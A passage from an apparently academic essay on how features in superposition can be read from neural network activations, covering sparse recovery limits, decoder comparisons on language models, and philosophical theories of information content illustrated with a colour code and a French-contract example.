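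The amount of noise therefore depends on the sparsity setting, because allowing more active units reduces the error. An analyst can make either K or the noise look small by letting the other grow. Noise also lowers the limit on K. For Gemma-2-2B with N = 16,384, Wainwright's threshold for the LASSO to find exactly the right active set allows about 120 active features, compared with 640 at the noiseless boundary.

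### New combinations of features

Fitting a decoder to examples doesn't guarantee that it will work for every K-sparse setting, so it may fail when the input distribution changes. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested several decoders on combinations of features that were missing from the training data.

They generated settings with K active variables, each with a value between 0 and 1, and encoded them with random directions. In the training data, whenever variable 1 was active, the other active variables came from the first half of the variables. In the test data, they came from the second half. The decoder had to tell whether variable 1 was above one half. A decoder that relied on the variables usually active alongside variable 1 would do well in training and fail in the test.

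The smallest case has three variables on two neurons with two active at a time, like the colour code. In the training data, either variables 1 and 2 or variables 2 and 3 were active together. In the test data, variables 1 and 3 were. A linear probe for variable 1 separated the training examples well but failed on the new pair, because the boundary between high and low values is not straight once all three pairs occur. Autoencoders failed to rebuild the new pair even when trained on the true values. Solving a sparse optimization problem for each input recovered all three pairs.

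They then increased N from 50 to 10,000 and compared the methods in the table. The match score is the average correlation between each true variable and its best-matching estimate, so a score of 1 means full recovery up to order and scale.

| Method | Directions used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LASSO solver for each input | The true ones | Accuracy of about 0.97 on new combinations at every N; match of at least 0.95 on familiar ones |
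| LASSO solver for each input | Learned by classical dictionary learning | Accuracy of 0.92 on new combinations while N was at most 500; match fell to about 0.3 at N = 10,000 |
| Linear probe | None | Accuracy of 0.83 on new combinations while N was at most 500 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Its own | No consistent advantage over the probe; match levelled off at 0.2 to 0.5 |
| LASSO solver for each input | The autoencoder's | Match of about 0.15 to 0.4, roughly the same as the autoencoder's own encoder |

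Comparing the last row with the control, the solver given the true directions, shows that the autoencoders' main problem was inaccurate directions. With 5,000 variables, the learned directions had a cosine of only 0.2 to 0.35 with the true ones. A TopK autoencoder activated the right number of units in this case, about 10, but only 3% of its choices were correct. With 100 variables, its directions were good, with a cosine of 0.93, but still only about half of its choices were correct, so the one-step encoder was also a problem in small codes.

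More data helped only the classical method. With N = 100, K = 10 and 47 neurons, its match rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 as the training set grew from 100 to 1,000 examples. The TopK and ReLU autoencoders stayed at 0.35 to 0.45 even with 100,000 examples, and one other type got worse.

A probe can be useful without recovering the features. With 10,000 variables, the linear probes had a match score of 0.07, but on new combinations they still ranked high values of variable 1 above low ones about 93% of the time. So high accuracy on one label is poor evidence that a decoder has found the variables behind the activity.

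For language models, Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared the methods on eight text-classification tasks, such as identifying a news story's topic or a document's language. They trained a classifier on each method's output and ran everything with three random seeds. On layer 4 of Pythia-70M, with 512 dimensions and 2,048 directions, classical dictionary learning with a solver for each input averaged 92.38% accuracy, while the autoencoder and a probe on the raw activations both averaged 92.21%. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 directions, the solver averaged 95.79%, the autoencoder 94.63% and the probe 95.62%. The solver scored higher than the autoencoder on all eight Gemma tasks and higher than the probe on six.

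The advantage over the probe is 0.2 percentage points or less in both models, too small to matter in practice. The gap between the solver and the autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B is more convincing. For Pythia-70M the researchers trained on only 50,000 tokens, so that comparison is weak evidence about large, well-trained autoencoders. They acknowledge that the tests use familiar kinds of text, and know of no public benchmark that withholds known combinations of concepts. The experiments show that sparse inference is practical at this scale, but not that it handles new combinations in a language model.

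The simulations may also fail to carry over to trained networks because their encoding was random, while a trained network learns its directions from the combinations of features in its training data. Prieto and colleagues point out that helpful interference weakens when correlations in new data differ from those in training. In an extreme case, two features that never occur together in training could be given opposite directions. If a new input contained both at equal strength, they would cancel, and even a decoder that knew the true directions would fail to recover them.

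## What does an activation settle with no assumption, and what does each assumption add?

When active features cancel each other, a decoder can recover them only by assuming something about which features occur together, even if it knows the true directions. To see what each such assumption adds, we first assume only that an observer knows the encoding matrix A and that the activity contains no noise. The variables may take any values.

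### What the activity fixes by itself

Any two settings of the variables that fit the same activity differ by a null-space change. A weighted sum of the variables therefore has the same value in all these settings exactly when the same weighted sum of every null-space change is zero. Statisticians call such a sum estimable, and *Projection matrices and the sweep operator* (2024) defines the term by this condition.

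The colour code represents three colours as directions 120 degrees apart on two neurons, so adding the same amount t to all three leaves the activity unchanged. The activity therefore determines a weighted sum of the colours exactly when the weights add up to zero. It determines the difference between red and green, for example, but not the amount of red. If the activity is (1/3, 0), red exceeds both green and blue by 1/3, whatever the observer believes about which colours occur.

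The activity determines a variable's value only if that variable's direction lies outside the span of all the others. Otherwise, some combination of the other variables can have the same effect on the activity. For example, if red had one neuron to itself while green and blue shared the second, the activity would determine red. If the directions are random and there are more variables than neurons, the activity doesn't determine any variable.

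The weighted sums that an activation fixes are also hard to use in large codes. The weights in each sum are the dot products of the N directions with some nonzero vector y in the space of activities. If every set of M directions is linearly independent, y can be perpendicular to at most M − 1 directions, so at least N − M + 1 of the weights are nonzero. In the colour code this minimum is two, so the simplest fixed sums are differences between two variables. With 10,000 odorants and 500 receptor types, every fixed sum involves at least 9,501 odorants, and only 500 of these sums are independent.

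Medical imaging has the same difficulty, since a scanner often takes too few measurements to determine the image. Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, split an image into a part that the measurements determine and a part in the null space, which has to come from prior knowledge. The same split works for the activity −a₃, which equals a₁ + a₂. Two of the settings that fit it are red and green at full strength, and blue at −1:

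(1, 1, 0) = (1/3, 1/3, −2/3) + (2/3, 2/3, 2/3)

(0, 0, −1) = (1/3, 1/3, −2/3) − (1/3, 1/3, 1/3)

Two signals that produce the same activation have the same measured part, so a decoder that returns the wrong one errs only in the null part. Bhadra and colleagues call false structure that arises this way a hallucination. In a code with 10,000 variables and 500 neurons, the measured part of a signal with one active variable has on average only 5% of the signal's squared length.

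Noise makes the fixed sums less precise. In the colour code, if each neuron has noise with standard deviation σ, the estimated difference between two variables has an error of about 1.15σ. The inputs (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) produce the same activity even without noise, and noise added to that activity affects both in the same way, so it doesn't help tell them apart.

### Allowed patterns

The next assumption specifies which settings are allowed, without assigning them probabilities. The argument about differences between K-sparse settings works for any such set, so the activity identifies every allowed setting if and only if no two of them differ by a null-space change. Bourrier, Davies and colleagues (2013), in *Fundamental performance limits for ideal decoders in high-dimensional linear inverse problems*, study general sets of this kind. They also study decoders that recover only one linear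 feature of the signal, such as one instrument in a recording. For such a decoder, allowed settings may differ by a null-space change as long as that feature stays the same. This weaker condition doesn't make it easier to recover a single variable in the colour code, because every null-space change alters all three variables equally, so recovering one means recovering them all.

The table lists the settings that fit the activity −a₃ under several assumptions.

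| Assumption about the three values | Settings that fit −a₃ |
|---|---|
| None | (1 + t, 1 + t, t) for every number t |
| None is negative | (1 + t, 1 + t, t) for t of at least 0 |
| All lie between 0 and 1 | (1, 1, 0) |
| None is negative, at most two are active | (1, 1, 0) |
| Either sign, at most one is active | (0, 0, −1) |
| Each is −1, 0 or 1 | (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) |

Two of these sparsity regimes make recovery exact for every setting they allow, but they give opposite answers for the same activity and matrix. Exact recovery doesn't always require sparsity. If every value lies between 0 and 1, the possible values of each variable span a range of 1 minus the largest difference between two variables. For −a₃ that range is zero, so recovery is exact. For (1/3, 0) it is 2/3, so the dark red and the salmon both fit.

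If a set passes the test on differences, recovery is exact for every input distribution that stays inside it, as it is for K-sparse settings. The set can also be smaller than the set of all K-sparse settings. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* replaces restricted isometry with a condition that covers only the patterns that occur. For any two of those patterns, the directions of all the variables active in at least one of them must behave almost as if they were perpendicular. In Garfinkle and Hillar's example of six variables on five neurons, a₆ = a₁ + a₃ + a₅. With a₆ scaled to length 1, the isometry constant over all sets of four variables is 1, because variables 1, 3, 5 and 6 can cancel completely. If only neighbouring pairs around the circle occur, no two patterns together contain those four variables, and the constant falls to about 0.82. The activity then identifies every setting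 that occurs, although it would not identify every 2-sparse setting. This guarantee depends on the input distribution only through which patterns have a positive probability.

If the true setting lies slightly outside the allowed set, the decoding error can be several times larger than the setting's distance from that set. Suppose a code has 10,000 signed variables and 500 neurons. Setting one variable of average leverage to 1 and subtracting the part the neurons measure leaves 0.95 on that variable and values of either sign, typically about 0.002 in size, on each of the others. This remaining setting lies in the null space, so it produces no activity. If "everything off" is allowed, any decoder that gets allowed settings right must return "everything off" here, an error of length about 0.97. But the true setting is only 0.22 from an allowed one, in which that variable is active alone. Any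 such decoder therefore makes an error 4.4 times that distance, a ratio of √(N/M − 1).

Bourrier and colleagues prove a general version and note that allowing far fewer combinations of variables doesn't help, as long as each variable may still occur alone. This is consistent with Donoho's guarantee for approximately sparse settings, which uses the absolute sum of the leftover values, here about 17.

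### Typical inputs

A set that fails the test may do so because of only a small part of its settings. *Unsupervised Learning From Incomplete Measurements for Inverse Problems* (Tachella, Chen and Davies, 2022) shows that if M is above K but no more than 2K, then for almost every matrix the K-sparse settings that the activity fails to identify have dimension at most 2K − M. In the earlier example of two active variables and three neurons, this bound is 1, so the failures lie on lines. They have probability zero if the distribution is spread smoothly over each pair's values, which is all the observer needs to know about the distribution. If the inputs always activated a certain pair of variables in a certain ratio, they could all lie on one of these lines, and identification would fail every time.

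Random codes come with a similar guarantee, which *A theory of optimal convex regularization for low-dimensional recovery* (2021) calls non-uniform recovery: nearly every random matrix works for any one given setting. A brain or a trained network has only one matrix, so we need to know how many settings that matrix works for. Suppose a random matrix fails on each setting with probability δ. Then the failure rate averaged over matrices and settings is also δ, for any distribution of settings chosen without regard to the matrix. So at most a fraction √δ of the matrices fail on more than a fraction √δ of the settings. If δ is 0.0001, at least 99% of matrices work for at least 99% of settings. But which matrices fail more often than that depends on the distribution, and a distribution concentrated on the settings where a matrix fails can make it fail most of the time.

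An assumption about typical inputs can replace the limit on K. If 10 active variables exactly reproduce the activity of a random code with 500 neurons, the spark doesn't rule out a true setting with 491 or more active variables. But if dense settings have smoothly distributed values, their activities spread over all 500 dimensions and have zero probability of being an exact combination of 10 of the code's directions.

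The argument holds up well under noise. For an activity that points in a random direction, the probability that any 10 of 10,000 directions account for three quarters of its squared length is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A good sparse fit is therefore evidence that the setting was sparse, and the observer need not assume sparsity beforehand. The observer must still assume that dense settings aren't arranged so that their activities look like those of sparse ones. This check works only when K is well below M. In the colour code, every possible activity fits some nonnegative setting with at most two active variables, so no activity could show that the assumption of at most two active variables was wrong.

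### A full distribution

With the whole input distribution, the observer can calculate probabilities even where the allowed set leaves a choice. Suppose each of the three values is −1, 0 or 1. Each variable is active with probability p, independently of the others, and an active variable is positive with probability q. Of the 27 possible settings, two fit the activity −a₃. Their probabilities are

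blue negative: (1 − p)² · p(1 − q)

red and green on: (1 − p) · (pq)²

Dividing the first by the second gives the odds for "blue negative":

(1 − p)(1 − q) / (pq²)

These were also the odds before anyone observed the activity. Both settings always produce −a₃, so observing it rules out the other 25 settings without changing the odds between these two. The preference for one over the other comes entirely from the assumed distribution.

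| | q = 0.5 | q = 0.95 | q = 0.999 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.2 | 8 to 1 | 1 to 4.5 | 1 to 250 | 0 |
| p = 0.05 | 38 to 1 | about 1 to 1 | 1 to 53 | 0 |
| p = 0.01 | 198 to 1 | 5.5 to 1 | 1 to 10 | 0 |

The odds for "blue negative" rise as p falls, because one active variable becomes more likely relative to two. The two explanations are about equally likely when 1 − q, the chance that an active variable is negative, is close to p. At q = 1 negative values are impossible, and the full distribution gives the same certain answer as the set "no value is negative, at most two are active". At q = 0.999 that answer is still very likely to be right when p is 0.05, but at p = 0.001 the two explanations are about equally likely. Treating rare negative values as impossible is therefore a worse approximation in a sparser code.

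Knowing the full distribution is the strongest of these assumptions, since it includes which settings are possible and which are typical, but it doesn't always lead to the strongest conclusion. If the variables are independent and q is below 1, the distribution rules out none of the 27 settings, so it gives only probabilities for the settings that could have produced −a₃. Assuming only that at most one variable is active is enough to identify the setting here.

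A decoder defined without probabilities may still behave as if it assumed a distribution. L1 minimization returns "blue negative" for −a₃ in every cell of the table. At p = 0.05, this answer is right 97% of the time if q is 0.5 and 51% if q is 0.95. At p = 0.2 and q = 0.95, it is right 18% of the time. Bhadra and colleagues point out that adding a penalty is equivalent to assuming a prior distribution. For an L1 penalty with weight λ, the prior makes a setting less probable by a factor of e^λ for each unit of absolute value. This prior gives both signs equal probability, which corresponds to a q of 0.5.

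Sparse autoencoders also make an assumption about q. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) shows that the common designs, including ReLU and TopK, amount to one step of a sparse optimization that forbids negative values. The paper's alternative keeps the K units with the largest absolute values, along with their signs, so one unit can be positive for "man" and negative for "woman". Suppose a TopK encoder and this alternative both have the true directions of the colour code and receive −a₃, whose dot products with red, green and blue are 1/2, 1/2 and −1. The TopK encoder with K = 2 returns red and green at half strength, while the alternative with K = 1 returns blue at −1.

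Zhu and colleagues report that the signed version reconstructed activations better than TopK in tests on four language models. This is weak evidence that q is below 1 in those models, because a signed unit can replace two opposite nonnegative units, which helps reconstruction anyway. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues more generally that the encoder's design determines how concepts must be arranged in the data for each unit to respond to one of them.

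Tachella and colleagues show that if the allowed set is known and the activity identifies every setting in it, the distribution of activities determines the distribution of settings, so the odds can be learned from recordings. In the colour code with values of −1, 0 and 1, the activity doesn't identify every setting. For example, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) produce the same activity. Moving probability from one to the other doesn't change how often any activity occurs, so recordings of any length are compatible with any odds between them.

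Assuming independence would fix this. The settings (1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1) each produce a unique activity, and under independence the first occurs q/(1 − q) times as often as the second, so an observer could estimate q by counting how often each occurs. The estimate's accuracy would depend on that assumption, which fails for words such as "December" and "Christmas".

The allowed set is no easier to learn, because a world that contains only (1, 1, 0) produces the same recordings as one that contains only (0, 0, −1). Tachella and colleagues prove that signals observed through several known matrices with different null spaces can reveal the set, but one layer of a network supplies only one matrix. With 500 neurons and 10,000 variables, at least 20 matrices are needed, and 21 are enough for almost every choice of matrices if the set has dimension 10.

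### Knowing the directions

All of this assumes that A is known, including the list of variables. Suppose an observer believes that the two neurons carry only red and green. The directions a₁ and a₂ are linearly independent, so the activity determines both values without a sparsity assumption, and this observer reads −a₃ as red and green at full strength. If blue is added to the list, the activity alone no longer determines either value.

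*Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) states that in a linear model, adding columns to the matrix never makes a weighted sum of the original unknowns estimable if it wasn't before. So when researchers add a feature to their list for a layer, the activations may determine less about the features already listed, but never more, unless further assumptions are made. A claim that an activation determines a feature's value without such assumptions also depends on there being no undiscovered features that would make the value ambiguous.

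For a trained network, A is unknown, and the theorems showing that its directions can be identified assume sparsity. An observer therefore needs that assumption both to find the directions and to read the values. Even reading the difference between red and green, which doesn't require assuming sparsity when A is given, depends on that assumption here.

### Which claims of relativity hold

Given only A, an activation fixes M independent weighted sums of the variables, even before anyone specifies a sparsity regime. No choice of regime or distribution can change those sums. A regime can only select among the settings of the variables that match them, so it could never make −a₃ mean "red on, green off".

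If a feature's direction lies in the span of the others, as every feature's does in a typical code with more features than dimensions, the activation determines the feature's value only under some restriction on the allowed settings. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that the activity alone may therefore not determine whether a label such as "red is above one half" is true. For the activation −a₃, this label is false if we assume that at most one feature is active, but true if we assume that no feature is negative and at most two are active.

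Dependence on the input distribution is a separate matter and is often overstated. If the allowed set passes the test on differences, changing the frequencies of its settings doesn't change which setting each activation identifies. If the set fails the test, the frequencies matter and can reverse the answer, as q does for −a₃. They also matter if an observer has to learn the directions from the data, or if a decoder doesn't use all the information in the activity.

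The assumptions affect what an observer can infer about the setting from the activity, but not the setting itself. When the neurons produced −a₃, either blue was negative or red and green were on, whatever the observer assumed.

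## Whose sparsity and whose inputs fix what an activation carries?

One particular setting of the features produced each activation, but other settings could have produced the same one. To rule them out, we need a restriction on the allowed settings or on their probabilities. This suggests an argument that the information in an activation depends on what someone assumes:

1. When a layer has more features than dimensions, many settings of the features produce the same activation.
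2. An activation carries determinate information about a feature only if the settings that could have produced it agree about that feature, or if the ones that disagree are very improbable.
3. Which settings could have produced it depends on a sparsity regime, and their probabilities depend on an input distribution.
4. Neither the activation nor the encoding matrix determines the regime or the distribution.
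5. Nothing else determines them either, so an analyst has to assume them.
6. Features in superposition therefore carry determinate information only relative to an assumed sparsity regime and input distribution.

Premise 1 is linear algebra. Premise 3 is slightly too strong, since the distribution doesn't matter if the regime leaves only one possible setting. Premise 4 holds even for a trained matrix, which has traces of its training inputs, because how often each combination of features occurs can't be worked out from the matrix. Most of the dispute is about premise 5. Without that premise, the information in an activation is still relative to a regime and a distribution, but these might be facts about the environment, the training or the later layers of the network.

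Premise 5 also conflates what an analyst must assume to read the features with what makes it true that the activation carries them. A driver who reads a fuel gauge assumes that its spring is intact, but the gauge carries information about the fuel because the spring is intact, whatever the driver believes. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that an estimated code is meaningful only insofar as it consistently selects one sparse setting among the many that reproduce the activation. That condition applies to the analyst's estimate and doesn't by itself establish premise 5.

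### A contract in French

To compare the positions, take a layer with two neurons and three on/off features. "French" has the direction (1, 0), "legal" has (0, 1) and "recipe" has (1, 1). A French legal text activates the first two features and produces (1, 1), but so does an English recipe. Suppose that 200 of every 10,000 training passages are English recipes, two are French legal texts, and every other passage has at most one active feature. In training, (1, 1) then comes from an English recipe 100 times as often as from a French legal text.

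This is a deliberately hard case. In a random code with 500 neurons, no two settings with up to 250 active features produce the same activation, so a French contract would have its own activation. But trained codes aren't random, and keeping two settings apart does little to reduce the training loss if one of them hardly ever occurs.

### Amounts and certainties

Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication measures how much information a signal carries. As Dretske (1983) explains in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, learning the outcome of a fair die provides log₂ 6 bits, or about 2.6, because the six outcomes are equally likely. The activation (1, 1) occurs in 202 of 10,000 training passages, so it provides log₂(10,000/202) bits, or about 5.6. If half of all passages were French contracts and there were no recipes, it would provide 1 bit. Shannon's measure gives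 no number without a distribution, so the amount of information an activation carries, in his sense, depends on the distribution by definition.

But the number of bits doesn't specify what the activation is about. Dretske points out that we can average the amounts of information in two messages, but not their contents. Isaac (2018) argues in *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information* that Shannon's theory already contains an adequate account of content, contrary to the usual view that it covers only quantity.

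On Dretske's own account, a signal carries the information that something is so if its probability is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given that knowledge alone. He had three reasons for requiring a probability of 1. First, with a threshold of 0.9, a signal could carry each of two pieces of information but not both together, because their joint probability might be below 0.9. Second, information could disappear along a chain. If one layer indicates a fact about the text with probability 0.91, and the next layer indicates the first layer's state with the same probability, the second layer may indicate the fact with a probability of only about 0.83, which is below the threshold. Third, any threshold below 1 would be arbitrary and would break the link between information and knowledge. Someone who draws a ball from a bag with 94 red balls and six white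 ones doesn't know, before looking, that it is red.

By this standard, (1, 1) never carries the information that the text is a recipe, even when it is one, because a French contract could also have produced it. Dretske makes the same point with twins. If Johnny rarely comes home this early but might, you can't know that it is Jimmy by seeing Jimmy come through the door. The activation does carry the information that the text is either a recipe or a French legal text. In this account, what matters is which settings are possible, not their exact frequencies, so premise 3 needs a sparsity regime but not a full input distribution.

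But the definition depends on two other things. One is what the receiver already knows. A chess player who learns that a knight is not on one square also learns where it is, if the player already knows that only one other square is possible. In a language model, later layers also receive activations from earlier words. If those establish that the text is in French, (1, 1) carries the information that it is a French legal text. This dependence doesn't involve an analyst, because the background knowledge is inside the network.

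The definition also depends on what Dretske calls channel conditions. A voltmeter's pointer carries information about the voltage only if its spring is not weakening. If every logical possibility counted, no instrument would carry information. He therefore treats certain conditions as fixed and assigns zero probability to their failures, which he calls irrelevant alternatives. He concedes an "arbitrary or pragmatic element" in choosing these conditions, but argues that our ordinary concepts have it too. Whether a room is empty depends on whether dust and air molecules count as things, yet people can still be right or wrong about it.

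A sparsity regime could be a channel condition of this kind. If we treat French legal texts as an irrelevant alternative, (1, 1) carries the information "recipe" whenever the text is a recipe. It still doesn't carry that information when the text is a French contract, because Dretske does not allow false information. But the features of the text are what the activation is supposed to indicate, whereas a voltmeter's spring is part of the instrument, so banning a particular combination of features fixes part of the answer in advance. A general limit, such as at most 100 active features in a short passage, seems more like a background condition because it favours no particular reading.

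### Signals that only change the odds

Many philosophers think that requiring a probability of 1 is too strict, because few events make another event certain. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, made this his central objection to Dretske, though he thought the general plan could survive without the requirement. Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, instead measures the information in a signal by how much it changes probabilities. In his models, nature picks a state at random, a sender observes it and sends a signal, and a receiver acts on the signal. The probabilities of the states are part of the game, so they are facts about the players' world.

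Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, describe a version of his account in which the content of a signal is a list with one entry for each state. The entry is

log₂(probability of the state given the signal / probability of the state)

Given (1, 1), the probability of "recipe" rises from 0.02 to 0.99 and that of "French legal text" from 0.0002 to 0.0099. The odds between the two don't change, so both become 49.5 times more probable and both entries are 5.6. All the other entries are minus infinity. The list therefore doesn't give the common explanation more weight than the rare one. Shea and colleagues prefer to list the probabilities given the signal, here 0.99 and 0.01, which give "recipe" much more weight and depend on the full distribution.

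Stegmann's *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information* compares how three other theories treat "wild" signals, which occur without the thing they usually accompany. The French contract's activation is wild with respect to "recipe". In Nicholas Shea's 2007 theory, a type of signal carries information about whatever it makes more likely, provided there is an underlying reason for the connection. This seems to imply that the activation carries the false information that the text is a recipe. In Ruth Millikan's theory of local information, only signals connected to their subject in the usual way carry information about it, so the activation carries no information about recipes. Andrea Scarantino and Gualtiero Piccinini hold that wild signals carry only the information that something is probable, such as "this is probably a recipe", which would be true even when the text is a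 contract.

Stegmann objects that Millikan's answer undermines the theory it is meant to protect, because it makes information depend on more than correlation. Scarantino and Piccinini avoid this problem, but the statement their account preserves is about 202 passages, 200 of which are recipes. It doesn't identify the features of the passage the network is processing.

### Sparsity as a fact about the environment

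A realist about information would reject premise 5 because anyone can count how often French contracts occur, so nobody has to assume it. Food odours also contain a limited number of molecules whether or not a neuroscientist knows it. Dretske, a realist in this sense, argues that information existed before there were minds, and that its dependence on a receiver's knowledge doesn't make it subjective.

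This reply works only if there is a single environment to count in. The table shows three sets of inputs that the same network might receive.

| Inputs | English recipes per 10,000 | French legal texts per 10,000 | Chance of a recipe, given (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | 200 | 2 | 99% |
| A Canadian court's translation service | 2 | 1,000 | 0.2% |
| Sorting French contracts from French novels | 0 | 5,000 | 0% |

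All three rows are true, but they support opposite readings of the same activation. If the court's documents make up about a sixth of the network's inputs and the rest resemble the pretraining text, the two readings are equally likely. In the sorting task, (1, 1) carries the information that the text is a French legal text, even under Dretske's strict definition.

Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. An event belongs to many classes, and its probability can change with the class we choose. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, notes that people usually raise the problem against theories that define probability as frequency. He argues that the main alternatives have versions of it too. The theories that seem to escape it, he argues, leave unclear why probabilities should guide our reasoning and actions.

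Choosing the narrowest class does not help. The contract belongs to the class of contracts in French sent to this court this morning, and in that class the probability of "French legal text" is 1 before the network processes anything. By any of these definitions, the activation would then carry no information about whether the contract is French legal text, because no activation could change that probability. The class must be wide enough to contain alternatives, and the facts about a single document don't determine how wide.

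Stegmann reports that Millikan's concern with reference classes led her to give up the view that natural information exists objectively in the world. She now treats it as something a particular organism can use. A less drastic response is to choose the class according to the question, as Shea does in *Representation in Cognitive Science*. To explain why a system came to work as it does, he uses the conditions under which evolution or learning shaped it. To predict whether it will succeed, he uses the conditions in which it will operate. In the example, the pretraining row explains why the network produces (1, 1) for recipes, and the court's row lets us predict how often that will cause errors. Each question has a definite answer, but the information is still relative to a distribution.

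The realist has a stronger case when a combination is impossible rather than just rare. Every whale is an animal, so "whale" never occurs without "animal" in any reference class of correctly labelled inputs, whether pretraining text or court documents. But French legal texts are rare in the example only because of how someone collected the training text. Dretske requires information to rest on lawful dependence, not coincidence, so he could accept the restriction on whales and reject the one on French legal texts. Most of the co-occurrence statistics that a language model learns probably fall between these two cases.

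### The distribution that training used

A historical reply gives a principled reason to choose the training distribution. The network has its weights because it was trained on particular inputs, so those inputs determine what its activations are about, whatever the network receives later. On this view, the French contract's activation is about recipes, and the network misrepresents the contract.

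Millikan, in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, defends a position of this kind against Daniel Dennett. She accepts that it is often unclear what natural selection or learning has selected for, but argues that this unclarity is local and leaves most content determinate within fairly narrow limits. Dretske also uses history, but to fix the content of beliefs, not the information a state carries. On his account, a belief's content is the kind of information that an internal structure developed to carry during learning. If the structure later occurs without that information, the belief is false. The French contract's activation could therefore have "recipe" as its content without carrying the information that the text is a recipe.

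But his strict definition makes this hard to apply. French contracts made up two of every 10,000 training passages, so (1, 1) never carried the information "recipe" during training either, and nothing could have developed to carry it. The historical reply works only if we weaken the notion of information or ignore the French contracts, and a billion passages would include 200,000 of them.

Shea and colleagues offer a way to ignore them without relying on an analyst. They consider senders and receivers whose rules have reached an equilibrium through a selection process such as evolution or learning, so that neither side can do better by changing its rule alone. The functional content of a signal is the state whose presence, together with the receiver's response, helps to keep both rules in place. In our case, the early layers are the sender and the later layers are the receiver. If the later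 layers respond to (1, 1) as they would to a recipe, that response reduces the training loss on the 200 recipe passages and fails on the other two. Only the recipes help to keep the response in place, so the functional content is "recipe".

This depends on the stakes as well as on frequency. Suppose a correct response to a recipe is worth 1 unit and one to a French contract is worth 150. Over 10,000 passages, always responding as to a recipe earns 200 units, and always responding as to a French contract earns 300. The later layers would then settle on the second response, and the functional content would be "French legal text" although 99% of the activations came from recipes. Shea and colleagues discuss a similar case, a vervet monkey's alarm call, which can mean "snake" even if most calls are false alarms. The historical view therefore needs to include how serious each kind of error is,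 which a thesis about sparsity and inputs leaves out.

It is also unclear which training history determines content. Developers usually train a language model on general text and then adjust it on a smaller, different set of examples. If they trained the later layers on the court's documents, the response to (1, 1) could change from "recipe" to "French legal text" while the layers that produce the activation stayed the same. Training may also stop before the network reaches an equilibrium, and the definition then assigns its activations no functional content. *Propositional content in signalling systems* (Birch, 2014) relaxes this requirement by defining content as the information a signal would carry at the nearest separating equilibrium, where different states have different signals. If that equilibrium kept (1, 1) for recipes and gave French contracts another activation, (1, 1) would mean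 "recipe" in the actual network too. But which equilibrium is nearest depends on a model of how training proceeds.

### What the later layers can read

We could also ignore history and look only at how the later layers respond now. Their weights are a fixed decoder inside the network, so no analyst has to choose one. Three ReLU units can read every text with at most one active feature:

French = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), legal = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), recipe = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

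For (1, 1) they return 0, 0 and 1. The rest of the network then receives "recipe" whether the input is a recipe or a contract, and whatever the frequencies are. This response is determinate and doesn't depend on an input distribution.

Whether the response has a determinate content is less clear. Calling the third unit a "recipe" unit assumes that its output is useful for detecting recipes, which depends on the inputs it receives. At the court, the same unit would be an excellent detector of French legal texts. Different parts of the later layers might also use (1, 1) in different ways, in which case no single interpretation would match how the network uses it.

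The consumer-based view and the informational view differ most when the rare combination produces an activation that no other sparse setting produces. Suppose the code is large enough for a French contract to have such an activation. By Dretske's definition, that activation carries the information that the text is French and legal, even if no such text appeared in training. But the later layers may have adapted to familiar combinations and may decode it incorrectly, as trained decoders often did in simulations that withheld some combinations.

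The signalling models contain a simpler version of this disagreement. A sender may use a different signal for each state while the receiver always does the worst possible thing. Shea and colleagues observe that the signals then have the same informational content as if the receiver always did the best thing. Skyrms says that in such cases the signals contain plenty of information, but it seems natural to say that the information has not been successfully transmitted.

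For the French contract, this means that someone with a sparse solver and the right directions could recover features that the network can't use. The solver's success matters if we want to know what information the activation makes available, but the later layers are the relevant decoder if we want to predict or explain the network's behaviour. Shi and colleagues similarly warn that the network need not use a feature that people can describe well in words. The consumer-based reply therefore makes explanations of behaviour independent of the analyst, but it doesn't show that unread features are absent.

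### Are the features the analyst's own?

All of these replies assume that "French", "legal" and "recipe" are the right features. A sceptic can accept premise 5 and also claim that the features are the analyst's posits. Shi and colleagues note that the standard model starts with a given list of features and their joint distribution, while the features of a trained network are usually unknown. Their definition of superposition also refers to a distribution, a class of decoders and a permitted error. So whether a network has any features in superposition depends on these choices.

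As in the colour code, a shorter list of features can remove the ambiguity. With only one feature per neuron, (1, 1) would mean that both features are on, without any assumption about sparsity. The labels would be awkward, since the first feature would be on for both French texts and English recipes. The three-feature list needs only one active feature for a recipe, but preferring it for that reason is an assumption about sparsity.

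The sceptic's claim has limits, because whether a contract is in French is a fact about the contract. If someone translates it into English, the activation changes from (1, 1) to (0, 1), and researchers can measure this without assuming any directions. The claim is also weak for smell, where the variables are real molecules, and for toy models, where researchers choose the features. It is strongest for units that an analyst has found in a language model's activations and labelled afterwards. Interventions can provide evidence even there, and Shi and colleagues require both an intervention on the feature and a measured change in behaviour for the strongest claims on their scale.

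Even if everyone agreed on a sparsity regime and an input distribution, that would leave some questions about content unsettled. If every recipe in the training text contained a list of quantities, and no other text did, the third feature could be "recipe" or "list of quantities", and no fact about how often features occur together would distinguish them. Frances Egan, in a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, objects that no version of the existing informational or historical theories picks out content as fine-grained and determinate as people assume mental representations have. She has also argued that Shea's account contains an unacknowledged pragmatic element, and that contents explain nothing in it.

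Millikan's claim that such indeterminacy is local suggests a partial answer. "Recipe" and "list of quantities" are close alternatives, and both labels predict the same activation for every text like those in training. Confusing a recipe with a French contract is different, because the two texts have no feature in common and a network that responds to one as if it were the other will make obvious mistakes.
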